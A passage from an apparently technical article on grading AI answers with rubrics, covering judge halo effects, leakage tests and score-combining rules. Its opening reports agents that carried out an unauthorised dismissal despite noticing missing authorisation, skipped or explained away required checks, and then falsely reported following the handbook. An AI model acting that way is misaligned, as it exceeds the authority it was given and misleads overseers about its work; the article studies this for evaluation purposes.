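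Panavas and colleagues read the failed trials and found four recurring patterns.

The first is that a request in the agent's inbox overrides the handbook. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. Another person, a vice president, ordered a dismissal by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial examined. In one trial it looked for authorisation from the two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead.

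In the second pattern, the agent makes the required check but ignores the result. A finance handbook required a manager's approval for items over $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the approval for a $7,500 item had come from a junior analyst, then explained this away by concluding that the analyst was the financial controller.

Other agents skip the check. A pharmacy handbook prohibited sending insurers requests based on laboratory results more than six months old. In one case the results were a day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file.

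In nearly every failed trial, the agent ended by reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Citing a rule is therefore poor evidence that the agent followed it.

### Finding, understanding or carrying out the rule

A failed criterion shows that the agent broke a rule, but the agent may have never found the rule, misunderstood it, or known it and done something else. Two follow-up questions can help distinguish these causes. For the dismissal task, the tester first gives the model the handbook in a new conversation and asks who may authorise a dismissal. The tester then quotes the rule and asks whether an order from someone else is enough.

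| States the rule from the handbook | Applies the quoted rule correctly | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Finding the rule |
| Yes or no | No | Understanding the rule |
| Yes | Yes | Carrying it out |

A new conversation matters because the model might otherwise defend what it has already done. The last row still needs care because the first question points to the rule. A correct reply shows that the model can find the rule when told what to look for, but it may not have found it during the task. The record of the agent's actions may show whether it did. The tester can also repeat the task with the rule copied into the request. If the model then complies consistently, it had probably missed the rule or lost track of it.

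In the dismissal trial where GPT-5.5 searched for the two named people, the record already shows that it had found the rule and worked out at least what to look for. Opus 4.8 also recognized that it needed a manager's approval, but got a fact about the analyst wrong. The follow-up questions would be most useful in the Gemini case, where the agent may have overlooked the six-month limit, or noticed it and assumed the results were recent.

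Models also break rules that are easy to find. Gao and colleagues added a general reminder to every request, telling Qwen3.5-9B to identify the requirements, plan a structure and check its answer before replying. The share of answers that met all three format requirements rose from 52.8% to 65.2%. The reminder contained no new rules, so in many of the original failures the model probably broke rules it was able to follow.

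### Conflicting and impossible instructions

Before grading, the rubric writer should make sure that a single answer can meet all the criteria. When Zhou and colleagues built IFEval, they removed illogical combinations, such as a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words. Gao and colleagues produced a "witness" for each of their 5,000 instructions, meaning a sample answer that a model had checked against every requirement.

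A witness for the lease task might be:

> - Give the landlord's agent 180 days' written notice (clause 22.1, as amended).
> - The fee is four months' rent: $50,000 at $12,500 a month (clauses 4.1 and 22.3).
> - After the $10,000 deposit, $40,000 remains to pay (clause 5.2).

The witness has 37 words and meets all ten criteria, so a conflict between the criteria can't explain a model's failure to meet one. Writing a witness can also show that an apparent conflict isn't real. Suppose the system instruction requires the sentence "This is not legal advice", while the user wants no text outside the bullets. The model can follow both instructions by putting the sentence in the last bullet.

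If the system instruction requires that sentence on a separate final line, the instructions do conflict, and the rubric must specify which one takes priority. If the system instruction takes priority, the check for text outside the bullets should ignore that line.

When instructions conflict, which one the agent should follow can depend on who wrote it. In the exit-interview task, the handbook's author has changed the procedure by email, and the request is to follow the email wherever the two conflict. In the dismissal task, the vice president's email also contradicts the handbook, but the vice president has no authority over dismissals under the handbook. Grading both tasks by the criterion "follow the handbook" would therefore produce the wrong verdict on the exit interviews. The rubric should name the source that prevails and quote the passage that gives it authority.

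The grading prompt in ReFormBench instructs the judge to score a requirement 0 if no answer could satisfy both it and another requirement. This keeps every score at 0 or 1, but the model loses credit for a fault in the task. The witnesses should make such conflicts rare. If one still occurs, the tester should correct the task and collect new answers, or remove the impossible criterion for every model.

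Some tests deliberately include impossible requests because real users make them. A user might ask the model to quote a 120-word clause in full in an answer of at most 100 words. The rubric could require the model to point out the conflict and either quote the clause in full or keep to the limit. It should accept either choice unless the user has said which matters more.

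## Keeping one judgement from influencing the other

Separate content and compliance scores are useful only if each verdict depends on its own evidence. Answer B has three short bullets with a clause number beside each figure, and this tidy layout may lead a judge to check the notice period less carefully. A judge that finds the invented medical waiver may grade the bullets more strictly. Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as mutually independent units, but a judge's verdict on one criterion may still affect its verdict on another.

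### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a judge's verdict on one quality shifts their verdict on another. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in 1920. Army officers had rated their men on separate qualities, such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Thorndike thought the ratings correlated too strongly and too evenly to reflect the men alone. The officers seemed to have formed a general impression of each man and let it influence every rating.

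A correlation between two scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because the same answers may be good in both ways. Suppose half of a set of lease answers come from a strong model that gets the content right 80% of the time and the form right 80% of the time. The other half come from a weak model that gets each right 40% of the time. Within each model, the two results are independent. A perfect judge would pass 60% of all the answers on content, 60% on form, and 40% on both. If the results were unrelated across the whole set, only 36% would pass on both. The scores therefore have a correlation of 0.17 even though the judge has made no mistakes.

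Real differences between answers can also hide a halo effect. A longer answer tends to include more facts but is more likely to break the word limit, which pushes the two scores apart.

### An audit of twelve judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit that tried to remove the effect of real quality from the correlation. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve language models graded each student essay on five scales. The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam.

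A statistical model, called a many-facet Rasch model, then predicted every score:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ.

The left side compares the chances of score level *k* and the level below it. On the right, *θ* is the overall quality of the essay, *α* the severity of the judge, *δ* the difficulty of the scale, *ρ* an adjustment for repeated gradings, and *τ*ₖ the difficulty of reaching level *k*. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are positive. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different scales.

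The judges' raw scores on the Brazilian essays had average correlations of .48 to .79, but after the adjustment their mean residual halo was .26. The residual still doesn't measure error alone, because a judge that correctly detects more merit in an essay than the other judges do will also score it above the prediction on every scale.

To compare the judges with people, Sunkavalli had 11 of them grade two sets of English essays on the same traits as two trained human raters:

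| Essay set | Median residual halo of the judges | Range across judges | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .07–.36 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27–.58 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human in either set. Sunkavalli added this comparison after a reviewer objected to a mismatch in the planned one, which compared the judges' results on Portuguese essays with human results on English essays. The planned comparison had suggested that the judges had more halo, and Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved.

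The measure also depends on whose scores are analysed together. The same human raters had residual halo of .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone, and .36 to .59 when the judges' scores were included. The audit is therefore not good evidence that language models are worse than trained people in this respect, and its figures cannot be compared with those from other studies.

### Changing one quality at a time

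Editing a text and grading it again gives more direct evidence than a correlation. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 short texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases. They designed each edit to damage one quality without affecting unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 scored the texts from 1 to 5 before and after. The table shows how far three of GPT-3.5's scores fell.

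| Edit | Grammaticality | Fluency | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 3.68 |
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.22 |
| Add details that the source doesn't mention | 0.41 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

A contradiction lowered the text's grammar score by almost three points, even though it left the sentence as grammatical as before. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for agreement with the source, but by less. GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, but its scores for unrelated qualities changed even more than GPT-3.5's.

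These judges are now old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones, but the experiment's design should stay useful for longer. The experiment also shows a limit of separate grading, because GPT-3.5 scored each quality on its own and still confused them. When a judge reads the whole text, a false statement can affect its scores even if it was asked about something else.

It is easy to tell the judge to ignore everything except the criterion it is scoring, but testers shouldn't assume that this works. *MATO* (2026), a study of how to adapt models to users' preferences, uses a typical prompt that asks for a score "based ONLY on the given criterion". When Hu and colleagues tried instructions of this kind, the improvements were slight and unstable.

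### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

A judge that grades a whole rubric in one reply has its earlier verdicts in context when it writes the later ones. Grading each criterion in a separate call removes that influence. Sunkavalli tested this with six cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six judges. This test was also not in the original plan, but it is good evidence that separate calls help.

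Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured the cost of separate calls. In September 2026 they ran three inexpensive judges on 5,003 verdicts that had human labels. Grading each criterion separately took 5,003 requests, compared with 1,021 for grading whole rubrics.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate calls, relative to whole-rubric calls | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
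| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the same whole-rubric request ran twice | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

The cost rises much less than the number of requests, mainly because the judge has to write out its reasoning on every criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for text that many requests share, such as the opening instructions.

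Separate calls did not make the judges clearly more accurate. In 16 of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets of human labels), the two methods' accuracies were within five points of each other. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and the other four split evenly between the methods. On the two sets with only yes/no criteria, all six comparisons were within five points. The larger gains that Pan and colleagues found in RUBRICEVAL are probably partly due to how they selected the criteria.

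Independence is therefore a better reason than accuracy for using separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo, though, so their results don't show how many of the extra changes came from it. The two methods also ran eight days apart, and a provider may have updated a model in between.

A compromise is to use one call for all the content criteria and another for the instruction criteria that need a judge. In the lease rubric, code can check three of the four instructions, so this takes two calls instead of seven. A verdict on the notice period could still influence the one on the fee, but the judge would check the citations without seeing either verdict. Neither study tested this arrangement.

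### Hiding what a judge doesn't need

Separate calls leave the whole answer in view. Blinding goes further by withholding information that could sway a verdict. Each way of separating the two judgements has a cost:

| Separation | What it removes | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| A separate prompt for each kind of criterion | The influence of one kind's verdicts on the other's | The judge may read an ambiguous passage differently each time |
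| A different judge model for each kind | The effect of one model's habits on both scores | One model may be stricter, which widens or narrows the gap between the scores |
| Hiding the format instructions from the content judge | The temptation to mark facts down because the answer broke a format rule | A correct "50" looks wrong if the user asked for thousands of dollars |
| Showing the content judge only the extracted claims | Layout, tone and most effects of length | Extraction errors look like the model's errors, and order or table headings may disappear |
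| Hiding the document from the form judge | Any comparison of the answer's facts with the document | The judge can't see rules that appear only in the document |

The rubric writer can prevent some of these problems by stating the unit in the content criterion, as in "$50,000, which the answer may write as 50 because it reports thousands". The writer can also quote in the form criterion any rule it needs from the document, such as the one about `Sequence_Gap_Warning`.

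Using a different judge model for each judgement is the riskiest of these ways to separate them. Sunkavalli's twelve judges had similar correlations with human scores (.47 to .56), but the strictest gave 219 points less than the most lenient on a 1,000-point scale. If a strict model grades content and a lenient one grades form, an answer will seem better at following instructions than at getting facts right. The tester should measure the difference by having both models grade the same sample of answers for both content and form.

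Using a second model does not guarantee independent mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities without writing text. On Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

Even without seeing the lease, the form judge can still doubt a medical waiver that sounds implausible. For the citation criterion, the tester can also replace every figure in the answer with a marker such as "[figure]", leaving the clause numbers in place. The judge can then see whether each figure has a citation but not whether the figure is right.

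Code is the most reliable form of blinding. A program that counts words cannot be swayed by a wrong notice period.

### Telling the judge where each fault belongs

When one judge has to see everything, its prompt can still specify which score each fault should lower. *LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prompt to grade training examples for long-document tasks. The judge scores helpfulness, logicality, faithfulness and completeness from 0 to 4. If a claim is coherent but the source doesn't support it, the prompt instructs the judge to lower faithfulness, but "not necessarily" logicality. Format errors count against helpfulness.

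The rule about unsupported claims is worth copying, but the scales are less suitable for separating content from compliance. Helpfulness also covers relevance and whether the response answers the whole question, so a low helpfulness score doesn't show that the format was wrong. An omission can lower both helpfulness and completeness. The judge also gives all four scores in one reply. Five experts scored 500 examples, and their average ratings of response quality correlated at 0.74 with the judge's. This supports the overall scores but doesn't show that the judge assigned each fault to the right scale.

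Yuan and colleagues used another prompt to compare answers with a reference, and it is a better starting point for a content judge. It accepts harmless formatting differences but rejects an answer if a missing unit changes the meaning. Adapted to the notice period, the instructions might read:

> Decide only whether the answer states that the tenant must give at least 180 days' notice. Ignore its layout, length and citations, which other criteria cover.

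The citation judge needs the opposite rule:

> Check only whether each figure has a clause number beside it. An answer can meet this criterion even if a figure or clause number is wrong.

### A matched-pair test

A tester can find out whether these measures work by grading matched pairs, which are two answers that differ only in content or only in form. Each edit should change one kind of verdict and leave the other alone:

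| Edit to a lease answer | Content verdict | Compliance verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turn three bullets into a paragraph, keeping every fact | Should stay the same | Should change for the bullet criterion |
| Change "180 days" to "90 days", keeping the layout and citation | Should change for the notice criterion | Should stay the same |

Leakage is the share of verdicts that change when they should stay the same. The tester must also check that verdicts change when they should, because a judge that passes everything would show no leakage.

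To keep a pair clean, someone should check that every figure, name and qualification survives when an answer is reformatted, and that the length, layout and citations still meet the same instructions when a fact is changed. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) made answers less complete without making them much shorter by having a model drop some points and expand on others. They built 2,000 pairs of document-based answers, many of which differ mainly in faithfulness, completeness or conciseness, and asked judges to pick the better answer in each pair. The best judge at the time, OpenAI's o1, was consistently right on only about 55% of the pairs, so failing to notice a real difference can be as serious a problem as leakage.

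Suppose a tester takes 200 bulleted lease answers, rewrites each as a paragraph, and grades both versions on the notice criterion. If the verdict changes for 14 answers, the raw leakage rate is 14/200, or 7%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 4.2% to 11.4%.

Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because a judge doesn't always give the same answer the same verdict. The tester therefore grades the 200 original answers a second time, and 8 verdicts (4%) change. The 7% figure is three percentage points higher. If three answers changed in both comparisons, the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points. The interval includes zero, so the 7% figure alone doesn't establish leakage. At these rates, the tester would need about 700 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

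It is realistic to expect a judge to change 4% of its verdicts when a request is rerun. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated whole-rubric requests on yes/no criteria for chemistry answers, each judge changed between 4% and 5% of its verdicts, although the sample had only 95 verdicts.

The direction of the changes can be more informative than their number, because a judge that is merely inconsistent should change passes to fails about as often as fails to passes. Suppose 12 of the 14 verdicts went from pass to fail when the bullets became a paragraph, and only 2 went the other way. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The pass rate on the criterion has fallen by 10/200, or five percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 8.6. This is good evidence of leakage, and the drop is large enough to matter, since a model that habitually writes paragraphs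 could score about five points lower on this criterion than an equally accurate model that writes bullets.

To test for leakage in the other direction, the tester changes a fact in each answer and counts how many verdicts change on citations, tone or any other instruction that a judge checks. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that leakage could be worse in this direction, so it's a mistake to test only how formatting affects verdicts on content.

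If the tester grades all six content criteria for each answer, one misreading can change several of the 1,200 verdicts, so they are not independent. The confidence interval should then come from repeatedly resampling whole answers.

### Checking the judge on each kind of criterion

A judge without leakage can still be wrong, so its verdicts should also be compared with human ones. A single agreement figure can be misleading if a rubric has many more criteria of one kind. Suppose a test set has 900 content verdicts and 100 instruction verdicts, and a judge agrees with people on 95% of the former and 60% of the latter. It agrees on 915 of the 1,000, or 91.5%. The pooled figure is high, but the compliance score would be close to useless. The agreement of over 90% reported for CL-bench is pooled in this way.

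RUBRICEVAL gives accuracy for each kind of criterion. The figures are percentages, and "all criteria" also includes quality and style:

| Judge | Content | Form | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| o3-mini | 81.0 | 87.3 | 81.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.2 |

The last column doesn't show that GPT-4o was weaker on form and o3-mini was weaker on content. The averages for form hide further differences. On criteria about order, GPT-4o scored 61.3% and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes format checks as typically clear-cut, and content quality and tone as harder to judge. That may be true of many rubrics, but GPT-4o's results show that it isn't safe to assume.

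The tester should have people label a separate sample of each kind of verdict. A random sample of 100 verdicts from the invented test set would contain only about ten instruction verdicts. If the judge agreed with people on nine of those ten, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from 60% to 98%. With 100 instruction verdicts and the same 90% agreement, it would run from 83% to 94%.

A judge's agreement with people can also look high because most answers comply. If 90 of 100 answers meet the citation criterion, a judge that marks every answer "met" agrees with people 90% of the time. The tester should also report balanced accuracy for each kind of judgement, which would be only 50% for that judge.

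These checks need repeating when a provider updates the judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that each newer model was either stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. For a mixed rubric, the tester would need a fixed set of answers for each kind of criterion, since an update could affect how the judge grades only one kind.

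Human labellers need the same precautions as the judge. The trained raters in Sunkavalli's audit still showed some halo effect too, so a person who has just failed an answer for its layout shouldn't then label its facts. Different people can label content and compliance with instructions, or the same person can label them on different days, with the content labels based on extracted claims.

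## Combining the two results or reporting them apart

After grading content and compliance, an evaluator has to decide whether to combine the verdicts into one score. The same verdicts on the two lease answers can produce a tie, a win for Answer A or a win for Answer B, depending on the rule for combining them.

### Six rules applied to the lease answers

In the table, *C* is the content score, *I* is the compliance score and *F* is the flat score. The last column gives the result for a blank page, which meets one content criterion and three instruction criteria.

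| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat score | (6*C* + 4*I*) / 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Content weighted 0.8 | 0.8*C* + 0.2*I* | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Strict pass | 1 if *C* = *I* = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content gate | *F* if *C* = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction gate | *C* if *I* = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two scores | *C* and *I* | 1.00 and 0.25 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.17 and 0.75 |

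The flat score works best when all the criteria are the same kind and matter about equally. With a mixed rubric, it applies a weight that nobody chose. If content has weight *w*, Answer A scores *w* + 0.25(1 − *w*) and Answer B scores 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*). The scores are equal at *w* = 0.6, the weight implicit in the flat score.

The same calculation works for any two answers or models when one leads on content by Δ*C* and the other leads on compliance by Δ*I*. They tie at

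*w* = Δ*I* / (Δ*C* + Δ*I*),

which for the lease answers is 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.6. Anyone who gives content more weight than that should prefer Answer A.

An explicit weight suits a leaderboard that has to report one number and whose maintainers can defend their priorities. It also makes the total less sensitive to how the rubric's writer divided up the criteria. Under flat scoring the two answers tied, and merging the bullet criteria put one ahead while splitting them put the other ahead. With content weighted at 0.8, Answer A scores between 0.84 and 0.87 in all three versions of the rubric, and Answer B always scores 0.60.

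*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to financial spreadsheets. Between 105 and 126 of its 129 criteria apply to a given task, but each of the 12 categories has the same weight in every task.

The strict pass suits deciding whether an answer can go out unedited, but judging errors add up in a long rubric. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a 100-criterion task passes only 37% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore require every final calculation to be correct, which code can check, but tolerate a few other violations at each level of importance. Even with this allowance, the best agent passed only 16% of the tasks.

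### Hard gates and softer ones

A content gate makes sense when one error makes the rest of the work worthless. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a task in which an agent programs a cutting machine. The program scores zero if it would make the tool collide with or gouge the part, no matter how closely the simulated shape matches the reference.

An instruction gate is appropriate when software has to read the output, as with the form that Answer A's paragraphs would leave blank.

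Both gates in the table are too broad for the lease task. An answer whose only error was failing to subtract the deposit would have a flat score of 0.90, but the content gate would give it zero. The instruction gate would also give zero to an otherwise perfect answer with 101 words. A better gate covers only the mandatory criteria, such as the notice period and the ban on unsupported claims. The answer with the deposit error would then keep its 0.90, and Answer B would still get zero.

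Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built narrow gates into a reward for training models that read images, so that extras could not make up for essential failures. The reward is

reward = *m*(content) × *m*(format) × weighted sum of the criteria,

where each *m* is 1 or 0. The content gate closes if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. The format gate closes for serious faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages. An instruction specific to one task is an ordinary criterion within the sum.

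If the lease facts are essential and the instructions are not, Answer A passes both gates and Answer B scores zero. Models trained with this reward scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained with rewards based on task-level checks. The method also changed how the grader checked each criterion, so the gates may account for only part of the gain.

A cap is milder than a gate. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, failing a required criterion limits the score to a set maximum, for example 0.60. With a cap of 0.60, a lease answer that was perfect except for the notice period would fall from 0.90 to 0.60, and Answer B would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. The cap has no effect on answers that score below it.

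The benchmark's designers rejected pass/fail grading because it would put four of the tested models between 1% and 4%, too close together to compare.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing slides, also rejects a hard gate because it would give zero to an attempt that made real progress. It instead gives partial credit for critical criteria and limits how much an agent can lose by failing the others.

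Gates also magnify judging errors. Suppose a judge wrongly fails each of the six content criteria 3% of the time. A perfect lease answer would lose an average of about 0.02 from its flat score, but it would score zero 17% of the time under the content gate. A tester should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on each gated criterion before using the gate.

### The gate in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding has combined two judgements since its first version, designed in 2024. It counts an answer as accurate only if the answer addresses the user's request and the prompt supports every claim in it.

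Without the first judgement, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The reply is fully grounded but useless, so the benchmark counts it as inaccurate.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer. The grounding score is the average of their results. The check on whether an answer follows the request is more lenient, because it disqualifies the answer only if all three models find a major problem.

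Jacovi and colleagues report that the gate lowered scores by 1–5%. It also reversed the order of the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The gap between the two models is smaller than the margin of error on each score (about 1.8 points) both with and without the gate, so neither order is well established.

The gate probably missed most of the unresponsive answers. In a test on 450 answers with known labels, the three request judges had false-negative rates of 63%, 74% and 81%. A false negative could be either an unresponsive answer that the judge passed or a responsive one that it rejected, depending on which class is "positive". The paper describes the task as detecting eligible responses, which suggests that "positive" means responsive, but the figures suggest that it means unresponsive.

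"Positive" almost certainly means unresponsive. If it meant responsive, each judge would have rejected most of the good answers. Even if their rejections overlapped as little as possible, all three judges would have rejected the same 17% or more of those answers, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of a few per cent on the leaderboard.

On that reading, GPT-4o caught only 19% of the unresponsive answers. Since all three judges had to agree, the gate could have caught at most 19%, and it would have wrongly disqualified at most 5% of the responsive answers. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding, which is reasonable for a factuality benchmark. But passing this gate is weak evidence that an answer did what the user asked.

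Some format instructions may go ungraded. The prompt chosen for the request judges includes the user's request but not the rest of the task. In the example about economists, the requirement for exactly three bullet points is in the system instruction, so these judges would probably not see it, and the grounding judges do not check layout.

In the lease task, the user explicitly asks for bullets, so Answer A's result would depend on whether all three judges considered its use of paragraphs a major problem. Answer B would fail for inventing the medical waiver.

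Cheng and colleagues published version 2 in December 2025. It kept the tasks and the two-part rule but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the grounding prompt. On 320 answers with human labels, each new judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on accurate and inaccurate answers) was about 65 out of 100, so the grounding verdicts are still far from perfect.

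Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score in that release, 74.2%. This score is not comparable with the first version's top score of 83.6% because the judges changed. The main results also give only one grounding score per model, whereas the first version gave scores before and after disqualification, so readers could see its effect.

### A format gate in EverydayBench

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 tasks, including planning trips and comparing products on the live web. A judge scores each part of the agent's work from 1 to 5, but format acts as a gate, so an output that violates the required format gets 0 on every part.

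The total is a weighted average of these scores, divided by 5. A correctly formatted output with no useful content can therefore score 20%, while excellent work in the wrong format scores 0%.

The gate affects some models more than others. It rejected 1 of 308 runs (0.3%) by four high-scoring configurations and 33 of 462 runs (7.1%) by six low-cost ones, giving each rejected run a score of zero. The judge did not score the content of the rejected runs, and some of the agents had stopped without writing a file. Counting that content could raise the low-cost group's average by anywhere from 0 to 7.1 points, depending on how good it was. Grading the readable outputs would have narrowed this range.

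Other faults do not lead to an automatic zero. For example, if the grader cannot open a page the agent cites, the judge considers this when scoring the relevant part. Huang and colleagues reasoned that one such fault may matter little to the work as a whole.

A task passes if its total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Across 19 configurations, 31.7% of runs passed. With a cutoff of 75% the figure would have been 53.9%, and with 95% it would have been 7.4%, so a pass rate means little without its cutoff. The ranking of the models was much more stable, at least for cutoffs from 75% to 90%. Removing the minimum of 3 for each part would have let only five more of the 1,463 runs pass.

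### Reducing credit when a prerequisite fails

Answer B gets full credit for citing a clause for each figure, although the notice period it gives is wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this kind of error false credit propagation, meaning that a criterion earns credit, or incurs a penalty, when the condition that would justify it is absent. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit but doesn't always remove it.

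Before grading any answers, a language model reads the question and rubric and links each criterion to its prerequisites. Each of the three kinds of link has a retention factor, the share of a criterion's credit that remains when its prerequisite fails completely.

| Link | When it applies | Retention factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | The criterion makes more sense if the other is met, but has some value alone | 0.6 |
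| Strong prerequisite | The criterion has little value unless the other is met | 0.2 |
| Activation | The criterion is relevant only if the other holds | 0 |

A judge then gives each criterion a score *p* from 0 to 1. GEAR starts with the criteria that have no prerequisites, which keep their scores, and works through the rest. The adjusted score of criterion *i* is

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × ∏ⱼ [*q*ⱼ + (1 − *q*ⱼ)*λ*ⱼᵢ],

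where *j* runs over its prerequisites, *q*ⱼ is the adjusted score of each one and *λ*ⱼᵢ is the retention factor. The total is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If every *λ* is 1, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. If every *λ* is 0 and the verdicts are yes/no, each link becomes a hard gate.

In the lease rubric, the correct notice period could be a strong prerequisite for the citation criterion. Answer B fails the notice period criterion (*q* = 0) but meets the citation criterion (*p* = 1), so it keeps 1 × (0 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.2 of the citation credit. Its total falls from 7 to 6.2 out of 10, or 0.62, while Answer A stays at 0.70.

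This is harsh on Answer B, because the same criterion covers its citations for the fee, which are correct. Splitting the criterion by figure would limit the lost points to the notice period. The adjustment should apply only to the total, because Answer B did put a clause beside each figure, and lowering its compliance score from 1.00 to 0.80 would mix the two judgements again.

Lv and colleagues tested the method by using it as a training reward. They trained two small models on medical conversations, writing tasks and legal cases, changing only the rule for combining the criteria. The table gives average scores on held-out tasks over three training runs:

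| Rule used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than ignoring the links, probably because they discard deserved credit whenever the judge wrongly fails a prerequisite. The choice of links also mattered. Connecting criteria at random gave the Qwen model an average of 65.6, slightly below the flat sum.

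People labelled whether each prerequisite held in another 300 cases. When it did, GEAR kept 65% of the dependent credit and hard gates kept 23%. On a larger set labelled by the model judge, GEAR kept 27% and hard gates kept 19%. GEAR removes less deserved credit than a hard gate, but it can still remove much of it.

Lv and colleagues achieved more than half of GEAR's gain with a simpler fix, in which they wrote each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and kept the flat sum. The average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. For the lease, the writer could reword the citation criterion to require a clause beside each correct figure. That would improve the total, but the criterion would then test both content and an instruction, so it would no longer suit a separate compliance score.

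These results show that GEAR can be a better training reward, but they do not show that it ranks finished answers more accurately. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement. It grouped criteria into a hierarchy instead of linking prerequisites, so it does not contradict the training results. It suggests that fixing a poor criterion is usually more worthwhile than looking for a better formula.

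Lv and colleagues acknowledge several limits. GEAR cannot represent alternatives, such as two documents that would each prove a tenant's identity, or criteria that compensate for each other. It cannot supply a missing criterion, and it depends on the judge's scores and the links being right. Two people checked 180 links and considered 91.7% of them valid, but they did not check for links the model had missed. The retention factors are the same for every task, and the tests covered only three fields.

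### Publishing a total with its parts

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, reports separate results alongside one total score. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is tagged with one of five "axes": accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

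Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is

score = points from all criteria met / sum of the positive points,

with results below 0 raised to 0. They tested their own company's medical assistant on 1,000 difficult conversations and published the total (0.68) beside the axis scores, which included 0.73 for accuracy, 0.71 for instruction following and 0.58 for completeness. The total alone would not show that completeness was the weakest of the five.

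Since each criterion has only one tag, the total for a conversation is a weighted average of its axis scores, as long as no score falls below 0. The weight of an axis is its share of the positive points. If a benchmark publishes these shares, a reader can see how much each axis counts toward the total and recalculate it with other weights.

Negative points need care because they can count one omission twice. In one example, a doctor describes a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding will not stop. One criterion gives 10 points for saying to call for help in the first sentence or two, and another deducts 10 for not directing the doctor to emergency help. An answer that never mentions emergency help loses 10 points and also fails to earn 10. The example answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, so its score was (7 − 10) / 25, which is negative and becomes 0. Without the penalty, it would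 have been 0.28. The first criterion also combines a fact with its position in the answer.

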